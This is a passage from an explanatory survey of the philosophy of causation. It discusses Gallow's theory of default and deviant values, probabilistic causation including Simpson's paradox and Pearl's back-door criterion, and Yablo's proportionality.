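- **Endogenous Reduction:** removing an inessential endogenous variable from a correct model leaves a correct model.

A variable is inessential if it meets the conditions for removal given earlier. Removing it must leave every remaining equation surjective, meaning that the variable on the left can still take each of its values. An endogenous variable must also be "interpolated", Gallow's word for having a single parent and at most one child, with no arrow directly from the parent to the child.

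A variable can be essential in one situation but not in another. For example, we can drop Oxygen from the simple fire model when oxygen is present, but not when it is absent.

Removing one variable can also make another essential. In the full model of the vote, D is inessential, but it becomes essential once A and B are removed. The remaining equations are D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D. D is now essential because C has its own arrow to E, and removing D would give E = ¬C ∨ C, which is always 1. The permitted removals therefore always leave at least one variable between the payment and the result.

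If we accept all three principles, we can't hold Tammy's vote fixed to explain why the payment was a cause, because one of the correct models has no variable for her vote.

### One equation at a time

Gallow instead tests each equation by itself. The variables on the right of the equation for E take their actual values, regardless of where those values came from. E = e *locally* depends on C = c if changing C in this one equation changes E.

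In the model without D, the equation is E = B ∨ C. If we consider only this equation, B stays at 0 when we change C to 0, so E becomes 0. The passing of the bill therefore depends locally on the payment, but not overall.

In models where C doesn't appear in E's equation, Gallow links local dependences into a chain, much as Lewis did with ordinary dependences. Without some restriction on these chains, the theory would again count Chris's smoking as a cause of his survival.

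One restriction concerns contrasts, the values that the actual values replace. Gallow illustrates it with simplified neurons that stand in for events. Suppose neuron B can fire strongly, fire weakly or stay silent, and E fires if B fires at all. C fires, which makes B fire weakly when it would otherwise have fired strongly. B's firing weakly *rather than strongly* depends on C, and E's firing depends on B's firing weakly *rather than not at all*. Each link holds, but the contrasts don't match, and C's firing didn't cause E to fire. Similarly, the dog bite explains why Michael hailed the taxi with his left hand rather than his right, but the taxi stopped because he raised a hand rather than none. Gallow therefore requires the contrast at the end of one link to be the contrast at the start of the next.

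### Default and deviant values

Matching contrasts can't separate the vote from the story of the hiker and the boulder, because both have the same equations and actual values. Gallow separates them by ranking each variable's values from more default to more deviant. For a neuron, staying silent is the default and firing is deviant. In the vote, the payment and the passing of the bill are deviant, whereas in the boulder story the hiker's being unhurt is the default.

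His theory requires both the cause and the effect to be more deviant than their contrasts. The boulder's fall therefore didn't cause the hiker to be unhurt, and Chris's smoking didn't cause his survival. The rule also gives plausible verdicts about some omissions. Suppose Alice goes on holiday, her neighbour Bob breaks his promise to water her plant, and the plant dies. Its death depends just as much on another neighbour, Carlos, failing to water it, but few people would blame Carlos. If breaking a promise is deviant and minding one's own business is the default, only Bob's failure is a cause.

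In the draft, Gallow accepts that a theory using the distinction between default and deviant values is incomplete without an independent account of it, but he assumes only that silent neurons are default and firing ones deviant. *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2022) offers some rough tests. A value is probably a default if it is natural to describe it as "nothing happened", or as a state rather than an event. It also helps to ask what we imagine when we suppose that something didn't happen. If we suppose that a chef didn't poison the president's food, we imagine him making an ordinary meal. If we suppose that he didn't make an ordinary meal, we imagine him standing about. So standing about is more default than cooking, which is more default than poisoning.

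These tests rely on what people find natural to imagine, which can change with what they already know. Gallow notes in the draft that once we take it for granted that someone's food is poisoned, their death may look like the default. Until something settles such cases, a modeller can sometimes get the desired verdict by choosing the defaults, just as a modeller using the HP definition can by choosing the normality ordering.

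### The published definition

The 2021 definition, which Andreas and Günther set out in detail, replaces single chains with networks. A network is a set of arrows leading from one or more starting variables to the effect. We give each variable in it a contrast value. The network is causal if it meets three conditions:

- The effect's contrast differs from its actual value.
- Every variable after the start locally depends on its parents in the network. When those parents take their contrast values in its equation, and its other parents keep their actual values, it takes its own contrast value.
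- Every departure variable and every return variable is more deviant than its contrast. A departure variable is one from which a separate path leaves the network, and a return variable is one where such a path rejoins it.

C = c is a cause of E = e if C is one of the starting variables of a minimal causal network leading to E, and the starting variables and E all have values more deviant than their contrasts. A causal network is minimal if no smaller network inside it is also causal.

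The hardest of the five models has the equations D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D. We consider it with the network C → D → E and set every contrast to 0.

1. In D's equation, changing C to 0 makes D 0.
2. In E's equation, D is the only parent in the network. We change D to 0 and leave C at its actual value of 1, which gives E = ¬1 ∨ 0 = 0. E's contrast therefore differs from its actual value.
3. The arrow from C straight to E is outside the network, so C is a departure variable and E a return variable. The payment and the passing of the bill are both deviant, so this is allowed.

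The payment to Sammy is a cause because C has the value 0 when we evaluate D's equation and 1 when we evaluate E's. The network C → D → E passes in the other models that contain D, and C → E passes in the one without D, so the verdict is the same in all five models.

The payment to Tammy does not count as a cause. Changing A leaves B = A ∧ ¬C at 0, so nothing downstream changes. A network that starts from both payments isn't minimal, because it contains the smaller network that starts from Sammy's payment alone.

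The condition on departures and returns matters when a chain passes through a default state and continues. Suppose the hiker, unhurt, writes a letter home that evening. The boulder's fall and the letter are both deviant, and local dependence connects them through the ducking and the escape. But the boulder both threatened the hiker and prompted the ducking. These two paths meet again at the hiker's being unhurt, which is a default, so the network fails the condition and the boulder doesn't count as a cause of the letter.

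When two rocks hit the bottle at the same time, neither throw starts a causal network by itself, but the two together do. Gallow is inclined to say that such events cause the effect jointly and not individually. But Andreas and Günther point out that his definition counts each starting value as a cause without qualification, so it doesn't distinguish joint causes from individual ones.

### Must deviance pass through every step?

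Gallow suggests that if his theory is true, a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. One might then expect every variable along the way to be deviant. He calls this stricter relation "production", and thinks it covers the cases that people find least controversial. Andreas and Günther ask why he doesn't simply adopt it, and suspect that he is unwilling to give up some intuitive verdicts.

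A better reason, also in the draft, is that production isn't model-invariant. In a story from Gallow's later paper, Dalton disables a museum's alarm and James steals the jewels. The variables are D for the disabling, A for the alarm going off and J for the theft, and the equations are A = ¬D and J = ¬A. The alarm's silence is a default, so Dalton's act doesn't produce the theft in this model. But A is interpolated, and removing it leaves the model J = D, in which Dalton's act does produce the theft. To give the same verdict in both models, a theory has to let the chain from Dalton's act to the theft pass through the silent alarm.

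### Invariance without the reductions

Model Invariance covers *any* two correct models, but the reduction principles connect only models that differ by inessential variables. Many of the changes that caused problems earlier fall outside those principles.

For example, in the coarse model of the rocks, Gallow's theory counts both throws as causes of the shattering, but when SH and BH are added, it counts only Suzy's. Neither variable is interpolated, because SH has two children and BH has two parents. The verdict also changes at the first step in Halpern's alternating sequence. In M0 no arrow leads from A to B, while in M1, A = 1 and X1 = 1 together start a minimal causal network leading to B (if 1 is the deviant value throughout). X1 isn't interpolated, because its parent U also has an arrow to B.

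Gallow can protect Model Invariance only by saying that the coarser model is incorrect in each case. This is plausible for the rocks, since the coarse model presents the throws as working along separate paths. But this reply weakens the promise that one model is enough. Someone who has only the coarse model has to know it is correct before relying on it, and may not be able to find out without looking at the finer one.

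The railway switch is harder to explain away. Let F be 1 if Flipper flips the switch, R and L be 1 if the train takes the right-hand or left-hand track, and E be 1 if it arrives:

R = F, L = ¬F, E = R ∨ L

If flipping the switch (F) is more deviant than leaving it alone, F → R → E is a causal network and the flip counts as a cause of the arrival (E). We can add a variable S for the switch's position, with S = F, R = S and L = ¬S. The paths to the two tracks, R and L, then separate at S instead of F. Neither position of a switch is more default than the other, so S fails the condition on departure variables and the flip no longer counts as a cause. Endogenous Reduction doesn't apply to S because S has two children. Yet the model without S doesn't seem to contain anything false. Gallow could say that a switch someone has just flipped is in a deviant position, but then the flip would count as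 a cause of the arrival in both models.

The reduction principles also don't cover changes to a variable's possible values. In the case of the soldiers who receive the same order from a sergeant and a major, Gallow gives each officer a third option, ordering the corporal to stay put. Andreas and Günther object that the story mentions no such order. They add that without extra values or variables, his theory must treat the two officers' orders alike, because the only equation is E = C ∨ A.

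### The closed tunnel

Andreas and Günther (2022) grant that Gallow's theory handles a set of cases that most counterfactual accounts fail to handle, including preemption, switches and double prevention. Their later objections concern a consequence of its answer on switches. On this theory, only deviant values are causes. So if neither position of the switch is more deviant than the other, its position can't cause the train to arrive, but it can't cause the train to take the right-hand track either.

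They also describe a switch that does have a normal position. Paula is driving across a mountain range. She would normally take the tunnel, but it is closed, so she takes the old road over the pass. The closure caused her to go over the pass but not to cross the mountains, since she would have crossed them anyway. But the closure is deviant, and if her crossing is also deviant, Gallow's theory makes the closure a cause of the crossing.

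Let C be the closure, D her taking the pass, B her taking the tunnel and E her crossing. The equations are D = C, B = ¬C and E = B ∨ D, which are the equations of the vote with A removed. In both stories, only the defaults of C and E matter to the 2021 definition, and both variables are deviant. Gallow needs the answer "yes" for the payment in this model, so he must also accept "yes" for the tunnel.

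### Catching the ball

Someone catches a ball before it breaks a window. The window's being intact is a default, so on the 2021 theory nothing caused it, not even the catch. Andreas and Günther think this conflicts with common sense.

Gallow considers relaxing the theory. He could drop the requirement that causes and effects be deviant, but then Carlos's failure to water the plant would be a cause. He could instead require only causes to be deviant, as Andreas and Günther recommend. Catching the ball and Bob's broken promise would then count as causes, but Carlos's omission would not. The boulder would still not have caused the hiker to be unhurt, because being unhurt is a return variable in that network and has a default value.

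They add that this change abandons the idea of transmitting deviance, since an intact window isn't deviant. They propose letting defaults depend on what we take as given. If we know that the ball is in the air and don't expect anyone to catch it, we expect the window to break, so its staying intact is the deviation. This fits Gallow's own remark about poisoned food. It also means that a variable's default would no longer be independent of the other variables' values.

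### Giving up half of the demand

In his 2022 paper, Gallow rejects the principle that removing an interpolated variable never changes a verdict. He now thinks it is too strong because of two stories about burning a million dollars.

In one, two players each have a switch that can point left or right. If the switches end up matching, the players win some money. Otherwise, the money burns. The switches start out mismatched. The first player wants the money and flips his switch. The second player sees this and flips hers because she wants the money to burn. If F and H represent the first and second player's flips and I represents the burning, then H = F, and I = 1 when F = H. It seems wrong to say that the first player's flip caused the money to burn.

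In the other story, a flip arms a bomb. One armed bomb burns the money, but two cancel each other out. The first player arms his bomb. The second does nothing, but would have armed hers if he hadn't armed his. H now stands for his bomb being armed and P for hers, so H = F, P = ¬F, and I is 1 when exactly one of H and P is 1. The first player clearly did cause the money to burn.

P is interpolated, and removing it gives exactly the model of the first story, with the same defaults. A theory that gives the same verdict with and without P must therefore treat the two players alike. Gallow considers whether the players' intentions mislead us, since only the one with the bomb wanted the money to burn. But that player would still have caused the fire if he had armed the bomb by mistake while trying to save the money.

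The replacement theory traces changes forward from the cause. At each variable, we ask what would change if we undid *all* the changes already traced among its parents. We must include every deviant change. We may leave out default changes, but if we include one, we must follow all its effects until they come together again in a single change. In the game with matching switches, the second player's flip is deviant, so we must include it, and with both flips undone the money still burns. In the game with bombs, the second player's unarmed bomb is a default, so we may leave it out, and undoing the first bomb saves the money.

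The same rules change the verdict on the vote. In the model with D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D, Sammy's yes vote is deviant, so we have to undo it together with the payment to Sammy. E is then ¬0 ∨ 0 = 1, so the bill still passes. The payment is no longer a cause in this model, though it remains one in the other four. The HP definition gives these verdicts.

Gallow's theory still guarantees that adding an interpolated variable never removes a cause, though it can reveal a new one, and that adding or removing a variable without parents makes no difference to the causes among the other variables. This comes close to the "some" rule Gallow had hoped to avoid, since a cause found in one correct model remains a cause after these additions, but a non-cause may turn out to be a cause once the right variable is added. The guarantee doesn't cover variables with two children, so adding the switch's position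 to the railway model still removes the flip from the causes of the train's arrival.

The new theory does better with the ball, because ordinary dependence is now enough for causation. For the same reason, Carlos again counts as a cause of the plant's death. The verdict about the tunnel depends on whether taking it is the default for Paula. If it is, her not taking it is a deviant change that we have to include, and the closure didn't cause her to cross the mountains. If her not taking it is merely something that didn't happen, we may leave it out, and the closure did cause her to cross them.

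## Can finer populations or finer events reverse a probabilistic cause?

The equations in the models so far are deterministic. But not every smoker gets lung cancer, and many philosophers have proposed that a cause makes its effect more probable but need not guarantee it. On this view, C causes E only if P(E | C) > P(E | ¬C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C.

Patrick Suppes published the best-known version of the probabilistic theory of causation in 1970 and still defended it in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984). If C happens before E and raises its probability, Suppes calls C a *prima facie* cause of E. C is a genuine cause unless some factor earlier than C screens it off, meaning that C makes no difference to the probability of E once we hold that factor fixed. A falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm, but the earlier weather conditions screen it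 off.

These probabilities depend on a population, which we can divide more or less finely. An event may raise the probability of an effect in the whole population but lower it in each of the groups we divide it into.

### Two operations for kidney stones

Between 1972 and 1985, doctors treated 350 kidney-stone patients with open surgery and another 350 with a keyhole operation. The table gives the number of successes.

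| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery with both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. It happened here because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open-surgery group but only 23% of the keyhole group. This problem is usually called confounding. Charig (1995), one of the doctors behind the study, quotes a definition in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* on which confounding occurs when a third variable is strongly associated with both the treatment and the outcome.

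The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives conditions that rule out a reversal. If large stones had made up the same proportion of cases for each operation, open surgery would have had the higher success rate overall as well. A reversal is also impossible if one treatment's worst rate is better than the other's best. Here, open surgery's worst rate (73%, on large stones) was below keyhole surgery's best (87%, on small stones), so a reversal was possible.

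### When a finer division misleads

Now imagine the same table with different labels. Instead of the size of the stone before the operation, the rows record whether the patient had mild or severe swelling the day after. Open surgery now leads to severe swelling in 263 patients out of 350 and keyhole surgery in only 80, and patients with severe swelling recover less often. If we compared only patients with equally bad swelling, we would ignore one of the main ways in which open surgery does harm. Someone choosing between the operations should look at the bottom row, where keyhole surgery does better. (This assumes that nothing else influenced both who had which operation and who recovered.)

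The counts are the same as before, so we can't decide from them whether to divide the patients. We need to know whether the third variable is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, like stone size, or an intermediate step between them, like the swelling.

Dividing a population by a common effect can also create a false reversal. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, imagines restaurants that become popular because of their food or their view, where a good view also inspires the chefs. Suppose that 30 of the 50 restaurants with a good view have good food, compared with 20 of the 50 without one. A good view then raises the chance of good food from 40% to 60%. If a restaurant is popular whenever it has good food or a good view, the popular ones are the 50 with a good view and the 20 others with good food. Among popular restaurants, the chance of good food is lower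 with a good view (60%) than without one (100%).

### Two rules for choosing the groups

In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed a rule for how to divide a population. Let K contain every cause of E except C itself and anything that C causes. Then C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, K) > P(E | ¬C, K)

for every combination of values of the factors in K. Each combination is a background context.

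Under this rule, we divide patients by stone size but not by swelling. The rule also excludes a restaurant's popularity, because popularity doesn't cause good food. Since we need causal knowledge to choose the groups, the rule can't define causation in terms of probability alone. Most philosophers now think no account can. Wolfgang Spohn, whose account makes causation relative to a chosen frame of variables, disagrees.

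If a cause must raise the probability of its effect in *every* context, discovering one exception is enough to turn a cause into a non-cause. An acid poison doesn't make death more likely for someone who has also swallowed an alkali that neutralises it, so by this standard the acid doesn't cause death. Cartwright replies that each combination of causes has its own causal law. Brian Skyrms asked only that a cause raise the probability in some contexts and lower it in none. John Dupré required only that it raise the probability on average across contexts, a standard Ellery Eells called "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

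Judea Pearl's back-door criterion needs less information. We draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. To measure the effect of X on Y, we then look for a set of variables Z that meets two conditions:

- Z contains no effects of X.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

Holding a common cause or an intermediate variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it. A common effect blocks its path unless we hold it, or something it causes, fixed. If Z meets both conditions, then

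P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z,

where do(X) means that an intervention brings X about.

If stone size is the only common cause of the choice of operation and the outcome, Z needs to contain only stone size. Of the 700 patients, 49% had large stones. Applying this mix to both operations gives success rates of about 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery, which are almost exactly the raw figures with the operations swapped. Under Cartwright's rule, we would also have to divide the patients by age, diet and anything else that affects recovery, even if it had nothing to do with which operation they had.

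The overall effect is a weighted average of the effects in the groups, so if it is positive, the effect must be positive in at least one group. Weinberger concludes that dividing the population more finely won't make a correctly identified effect disappear. This holds as long as the cause doesn't affect the variable used to divide the population. Pearl proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups.

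This guarantees stability only if the graph is correct. If surgeons also tended to choose open surgery for healthier patients, adjusting for stone size alone would leave a path unblocked, and adding a variable for health could reverse the verdict again.

### The ball that hit the branch

Even the right graph for a population may not determine what caused a particular event. In an example from the philosopher Deborah Rosen, a golfer's ball hits a tree branch near the green and bounces into the hole for a birdie, or one under par. Hitting the branch lowered the chance of a birdie, because balls that hit branches rarely go in, but it was an essential step in how this ball went in.

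In *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality*, Rosen argues that such cases don't refute Suppes. "The ball hit the branch" covers many possible collisions, most of which don't send the ball into the hole. Given the angle and force of this shot and the way the ball bounced, a birdie was likely. So the same event, described more finely, raised the probability of the birdie instead of lowering it.

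In *Probabilistic Causality*, Salmon accepts that this method works in a great many cases, but he finds it artificial and doubts that it always works. His hardest case is an invented atom at energy level 4. It drops to level 3 with probability 3/4 and to level 2 with probability 1/4. It then goes to level 1 with probability 3/4 if it is at level 3, and with probability 1/4 if it is at level 2. Its chance of reaching level 1 is therefore (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 10/16, but this falls to 1/4 once it drops to level 2. If the atom then goes to level 1, its drop to level 2 was a step on the way, although it made reaching level 1 less likely. A finer description can't raise the probability here, because nothing affects where the atom drops except its type and its energy levels.

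The statistician I. J. Good suggested adding intermediate steps instead. Sherlock Holmes is at the foot of a cliff, and Moriarty is about to push a boulder onto him. Watson pushes it first, trying to make it miss, but it hits Holmes and kills him. Watson's push causes Holmes's death even though it lowered the chance of it. Good explains this by a chain of events from the push to the death, in which each event strongly causes the next.

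There is a mathematical limit to this method. Suppose that A affects C only through B, and that each of the three either happens or doesn't. Then

P(C | A) − P(C | ¬A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | ¬A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | ¬B)]

If A lowers the probability of C, one of the two links must also be negative. More steps of this kind only add factors to the product, and a product of positive factors can't be negative. Salmon, who credits the theorem to Paul Humphreys, notes that a step with more than two alternatives might avoid the problem. In the Holmes example, we could record whether the boulder is heading for him because of Watson, because of Moriarty, or not at all. Watson's push makes it more likely that a boulder he pushed is heading for Holmes, and Holmes is more likely to die in that case than if no boulder is heading for him. Adding alternatives doesn't help with the atom, because nothing happens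 between one energy level and the next.

Salmon's own solution relies on physical processes, but he also suggests changing the comparison. He describes a card game with the same probabilities as the atom, in which a toss decides whether the player draws from a pack with many red cards or one with few. A player who draws a red card from the pack with few had a better chance of getting one than if she had not drawn at all. This comparison is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on which alternative we choose.

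Another response is to let a single event cause something that events of its kind tend to prevent. Elliott Sober defends this distinction between single events and kinds of event, and observes in *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* that two cases can have identical probabilities and still differ in what caused what. In his examples, a squirrel's kick can cause a golf ball to go into the hole despite making that less likely, but when a plant survives being sprayed with weedkiller, the spraying doesn't cause its survival. Even the verdict about the squirrel is disputed, and Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, reports that philosophers disagree about whether causes must raise the chances of their effects.

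### Pills, pregnancy and thrombosis

Germund Hesslow challenged Suppes with a medical example in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, by producing a chemical in the blood. Pregnancy can cause thrombosis too, and the pills prevent pregnancy. The pills might therefore lower the overall chance of thrombosis and still cause it in some women.

Rosen replied that a particular woman's constitution might be such that the pills raise her risk. That may be true, but Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, argues that we don't need to sort women into types, because the pill can affect the same woman in both ways. Let X be taking the pill, M pregnancy and Y thrombosis. If the effects simply add up, the equations are

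M = aX + U
Y = bM + cX + V

where U and V stand for other causes. The direct effect of the pill is c, its effect through pregnancy is ab, and its total effect is ab + c. In Hesslow's example, a is negative while b and c are positive.

Suppose 10 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill get thrombosis, pregnancy adds 40 cases per 10,000, and the pill adds 10. Suppose also that the pill reduces the proportion of women who become pregnant from 60% to 10%. These invented figures give the following numbers of cases per 10,000 women.

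| Group | No pill | Pill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not pregnant | 10 | 20 |
| Pregnant | 50 | 60 |
| All | 34 | 24 |

The pill raises the risk in both groups but lowers it overall. As with the swelling, the bottom row gives the total effect. The other rows give the direct effect, as long as the table omits no common cause of pregnancy and thrombosis. Adding pregnancy to the model splits the total effect of −10 into +10 along one path and −20 along the other, but doesn't reverse it.

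The sum is less simple if the pill is more dangerous for pregnant women, because its direct effect then depends on who is pregnant. Weinberger uses Pearl's solution, which compares two hypothetical situations for the same woman. In one she doesn't take the pill, and in the other she takes it but is pregnant only if she would have been pregnant without it. The difference is the direct effect of *starting* the pill. To find the direct effect of *stopping* it, we hold pregnancy at its value *with* the pill, and the answer may be different.

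### Causes beneath the correlations

If the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancelled exactly, taking it would not change the overall probability of thrombosis. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, uses this possibility to reject theories that identify causation with patterns of correlation, including one he used to defend. Pills and thrombosis would each be correlated with pregnancy but not with each other. We would expect the same pattern if pills and thrombosis were independent causes of pregnancy, so a theory based on correlations would get the causal structure wrong. Exact cancelling would be a fluke, but these theories imply that it is impossible.

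Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws with independent noise terms. A noise term stands for all the small influences on a variable that the laws leave out. Suppose weight W and anxiety A both affect blood pressure H, so that H = aW + bA + e, and the noise terms for all three variables are independent. We could rearrange the equations to make W and A depend on H, but their noise terms would then both contain e and no longer be independent, so blood pressure is the effect on Papineau's proposal.

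Papineau's account also explains why some omissions matter more than others. Leaving out an intermediate variable only makes an indirect cause look direct, but leaving out a common cause can make a non-cause look like a cause.

Causal claims about single cases are less secure. Smoking causes lung cancer, but Jane Doe, who smoked, may have got hers from asbestos. To find out which caused it, Papineau recommends using a causal model of her case and holding variables off the relevant path fixed, much as Hitchcock does. He concedes that choosing a model means treating everything outside it as fixed background, and that this choice can change what counts as an actual cause. He leaves open how far anything beyond practical convenience constrains the choice.

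### Equations that leave the outcome open

Papineau's laws are deterministic, and he isn't sure that there are facts about single-case causation when an outcome is undetermined. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) offers a definition for such cases. In his models, an equation can give a set of possible values instead of one. For example, a patient may or may not recover on either of two treatments. If she had the usual treatment and didn't recover, she *might* have recovered on the other. An effect counterfactually depends on a cause if the effect might not have happened without it.

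When evaluating these counterfactuals, Beckers keeps the actual result for any variable whose causes haven't changed. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses a different counterfactual and argues that only its version preserves the predictive power of causal statements.

To deal with preemption, Beckers simplifies the model by removing arrows. In the detailed rock-throwing model, we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit (BH) to the shattering (BS). The equation for BS then allows every value that BS could have had for some value of BH, so BS is still 1 if Suzy's rock hits, but can be 0 or 1 if it doesn't. If she hadn't thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause.

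Removing an arrow is allowed only if no other path runs between its two variables in the same direction, and only if the removal doesn't erase a dependence that held in the actual situation. No simplification allowed under these conditions makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

Beckers also tests the new definition on a refinement. Suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing shouldn't count as a cause, but under a definition that Beckers proposed in 2021, it becomes one when a modeller adds an endogenous variable for whether her aim is accurate. Under the new definition, it isn't a cause with or without that variable.

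Other refinements still change its verdicts. In the coarse model BS = ST ∨ BT, we can remove either child's arrow, so both throws are causes until we add SH and BH. In the vote example, the payment to Sammy is not a cause in the model with only D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D. We can't remove the arrow from C to E, because C would still affect E through D, and the other two arrows represent actual dependences. In the full model, removing the arrow from Tammy's vote makes the payment a cause.

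The word "might" also makes causation too easy to establish when outcomes are not determined. If an unsprayed plant has even a tiny chance of dying, then a sprayed plant that survived might have died without the spray, so the weedkiller counts as a cause of its survival. A probabilistic version could take into account how small that chance is, but Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes the probabilistic extension as far from concluded. Probabilities may not be enough either, since they can be the same in Sober's golf ball and plant examples.

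## Was it the scarlet or the red? What happens when a variable's values are split

A modeller can add detail by splitting the values of an existing variable, without adding a new one. In the standard example, from Yablo (1992), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet chip and she pecks. Did she peck because the chip was red, or because it was scarlet?

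### Two models of one peck

Let Peck be 1 if Sophie pecks and 0 if she doesn't. In the coarse model, the variable Colour has two values, red and not red, and Peck is 1 exactly when Colour is red. In the fine model, the variable Shade has a value for each shade. For simplicity, suppose there are only four: scarlet, crimson, cyan and taupe. Peck is 1 if Shade is scarlet or crimson, and 0 if it is cyan or taupe.

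The chip's being red is a but-for cause of the peck, because setting Colour to "not red" makes Peck 0. In the fine model, its being scarlet is also a but-for cause, because setting Shade to cyan makes Peck 0, even though setting it to crimson would leave Peck at 1.

If both models are correct, meaning that each value of the coarse variable determines whether the effect happens, splitting the variable's values can't turn a but-for cause into a non-cause, or the reverse. If some coarse value would have prevented the effect, so would any of the fine values it covers. If some fine value would have prevented the effect, so would the coarse value that covers it, which must differ from the actual one because the actual coarse value guarantees the effect.

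Whether the ordinary sentence "if the chip hadn't been scarlet, Sophie wouldn't have pecked" is true depends on what colour the chip would have been instead. It is true if the chip would have been cyan and false if it would have been crimson. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" has the same problem, because "not scarlet" doesn't determine whether she pecks.

Another pigeon, which pecks only at scarlet, sees the same chip. Scarlet is again a but-for cause in the fine model. The coarse model is no longer correct, because a red chip might be crimson, and this pigeon would ignore it. Yet the chip's being red still passes the ordinary but-for test, since a chip that wasn't red wouldn't have been scarlet either, so the test can't show that "red" is too broad.

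### Enough, but no more than enough

We naturally say that Sophie pecked because the chip was red, and that the scarlet-only pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet. Yablo's notion of proportionality fits both judgements. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, sets out proportionality using a counterfactual version of screening off, on which c screens off c* from e if e would still have happened had c happened without c*. An event's more specific versions are its determinates, and its more general versions are its determinables.

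- c is *enough* for e if c screens off all its determinates from e.
- c is *required* for e if none of its determinables screens it off from e.
- c is *proportional* to e if it is both enough and required.

Sophie would still have pecked if the chip had been red but not scarlet. Red therefore screens off scarlet, and scarlet isn't required. Red is enough, because she would have pecked at any shade of red, and it is required, because she would have ignored a chip of any other colour. The pigeon that pecks only at scarlet would have ignored a crimson chip, so for that pigeon red isn't enough, and scarlet is both enough and required.

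James Woodward adapted the idea to variables. In his 2010 version, changes in the cause variable should correspond to changes in the effect variable, and the cause variable shouldn't have values whose differences don't affect the effect variable. Colour meets this standard because each of its values goes with a different value of Peck, but Shade doesn't, because changing scarlet to crimson leaves Peck at 1.

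Woodward later changed his mind about the extra distinctions. In *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), he describes two faults a causal claim can have. One is falsity, or claiming a dependence that doesn't exist. "Sophie pecked because the chip was coloured" is false because she doesn't peck at every colour. The other is omission, or leaving out a dependence that does exist. "Sophie pecked because the chip was scarlet" leaves out that she would peck at other reds. On this version, proportionality is a matter of degree and not a condition for a claim to be true.

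In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* on The Brains Blog, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo illustrate the change with two ways of controlling a light. A ten-position dial that turns on the light in five positions is now as proportional a cause as a two-position switch, because each gives full control over the light. By the same reasoning, Shade is as proportional as Colour. Rubenstein objects that this seems to remove any reason to prefer the more general cause. Woodward answers that proportionality permits the coarser variable but doesn't require it.

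### Can the wrong grain make a causal claim false?

Philosophers disagree about whether "the chip's being scarlet caused the peck" is false or merely a poor choice of words. Woodward attributes the view that it is false to Yablo, but Rubenstein thinks this attribution is a common mistake. Yablo wrote that proportionality wasn't a necessary condition for causation, and that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". Christian List and Peter Menzies, among others, do make it a condition of truth. They require that across the relevant situations the effect happens when the cause does and not otherwise.

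The main argument for the stronger view is that a cause should be what made the difference, and whether the red was scarlet or crimson made no difference. The view also seems to preserve the transitivity of causation, the principle that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Michael's taxi looks like a counterexample, because the dog bite made him raise his left hand but didn't cause the taxi to stop. If causes must be proportional, though, his raising his left hand didn't cause it to stop either. His raising a hand did, and the bite didn't cause that. McDonnell, in *Transitivity and proportionality in causation*, argues that either proportionality limits which causal claims are true or causation isn't transitive.

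This argument is good only for someone who is confident that causation is transitive, and other cases count against transitivity. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that in cases like the hiker who ducks, both links seem proportional, yet the boulder didn't cause the hiker to be unhurt. Gallow's matching contrasts also handle the taxi case without making proportionality a condition of truth.

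Phil Dowe observed that proportionality would also stop us from counting too many omissions as causes. Carlos's failure to water Alice's plant wasn't enough to kill it, because the plant would have lived if someone else had watered it instead. Unfortunately, the same is true of Bob's broken promise.

Preemption is a more serious problem. Suzy's throw isn't required, in Yablo's sense, for the bottle to shatter. Had she picked up her rock without throwing it, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so her handling the rock in some way or other screens off her throwing it. If proportionality were necessary for causation, her throw would not be a cause. Yablo himself noted this difficulty.

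### The case for counting both

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober give a mathematical counterexample to the stronger view. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. X is in fact 3. Citing that value is more specific than necessary, since Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22, but it would be odd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6. Woodward agrees with them.

Thomas Bontly's example is Socrates, who died from drinking hemlock. Another poison would also have killed him, but "drinking hemlock caused his death" is surely true. Bontly explains our preference for proportional claims by the rules of conversation. Speakers are expected to say as much as the listener needs and no more, so mentioning that the chip was scarlet suggests that the shade mattered. The claim may still be true even though this suggestion is false. Brad Weslake holds that proportionality affects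 how well a true causal claim explains its effect.

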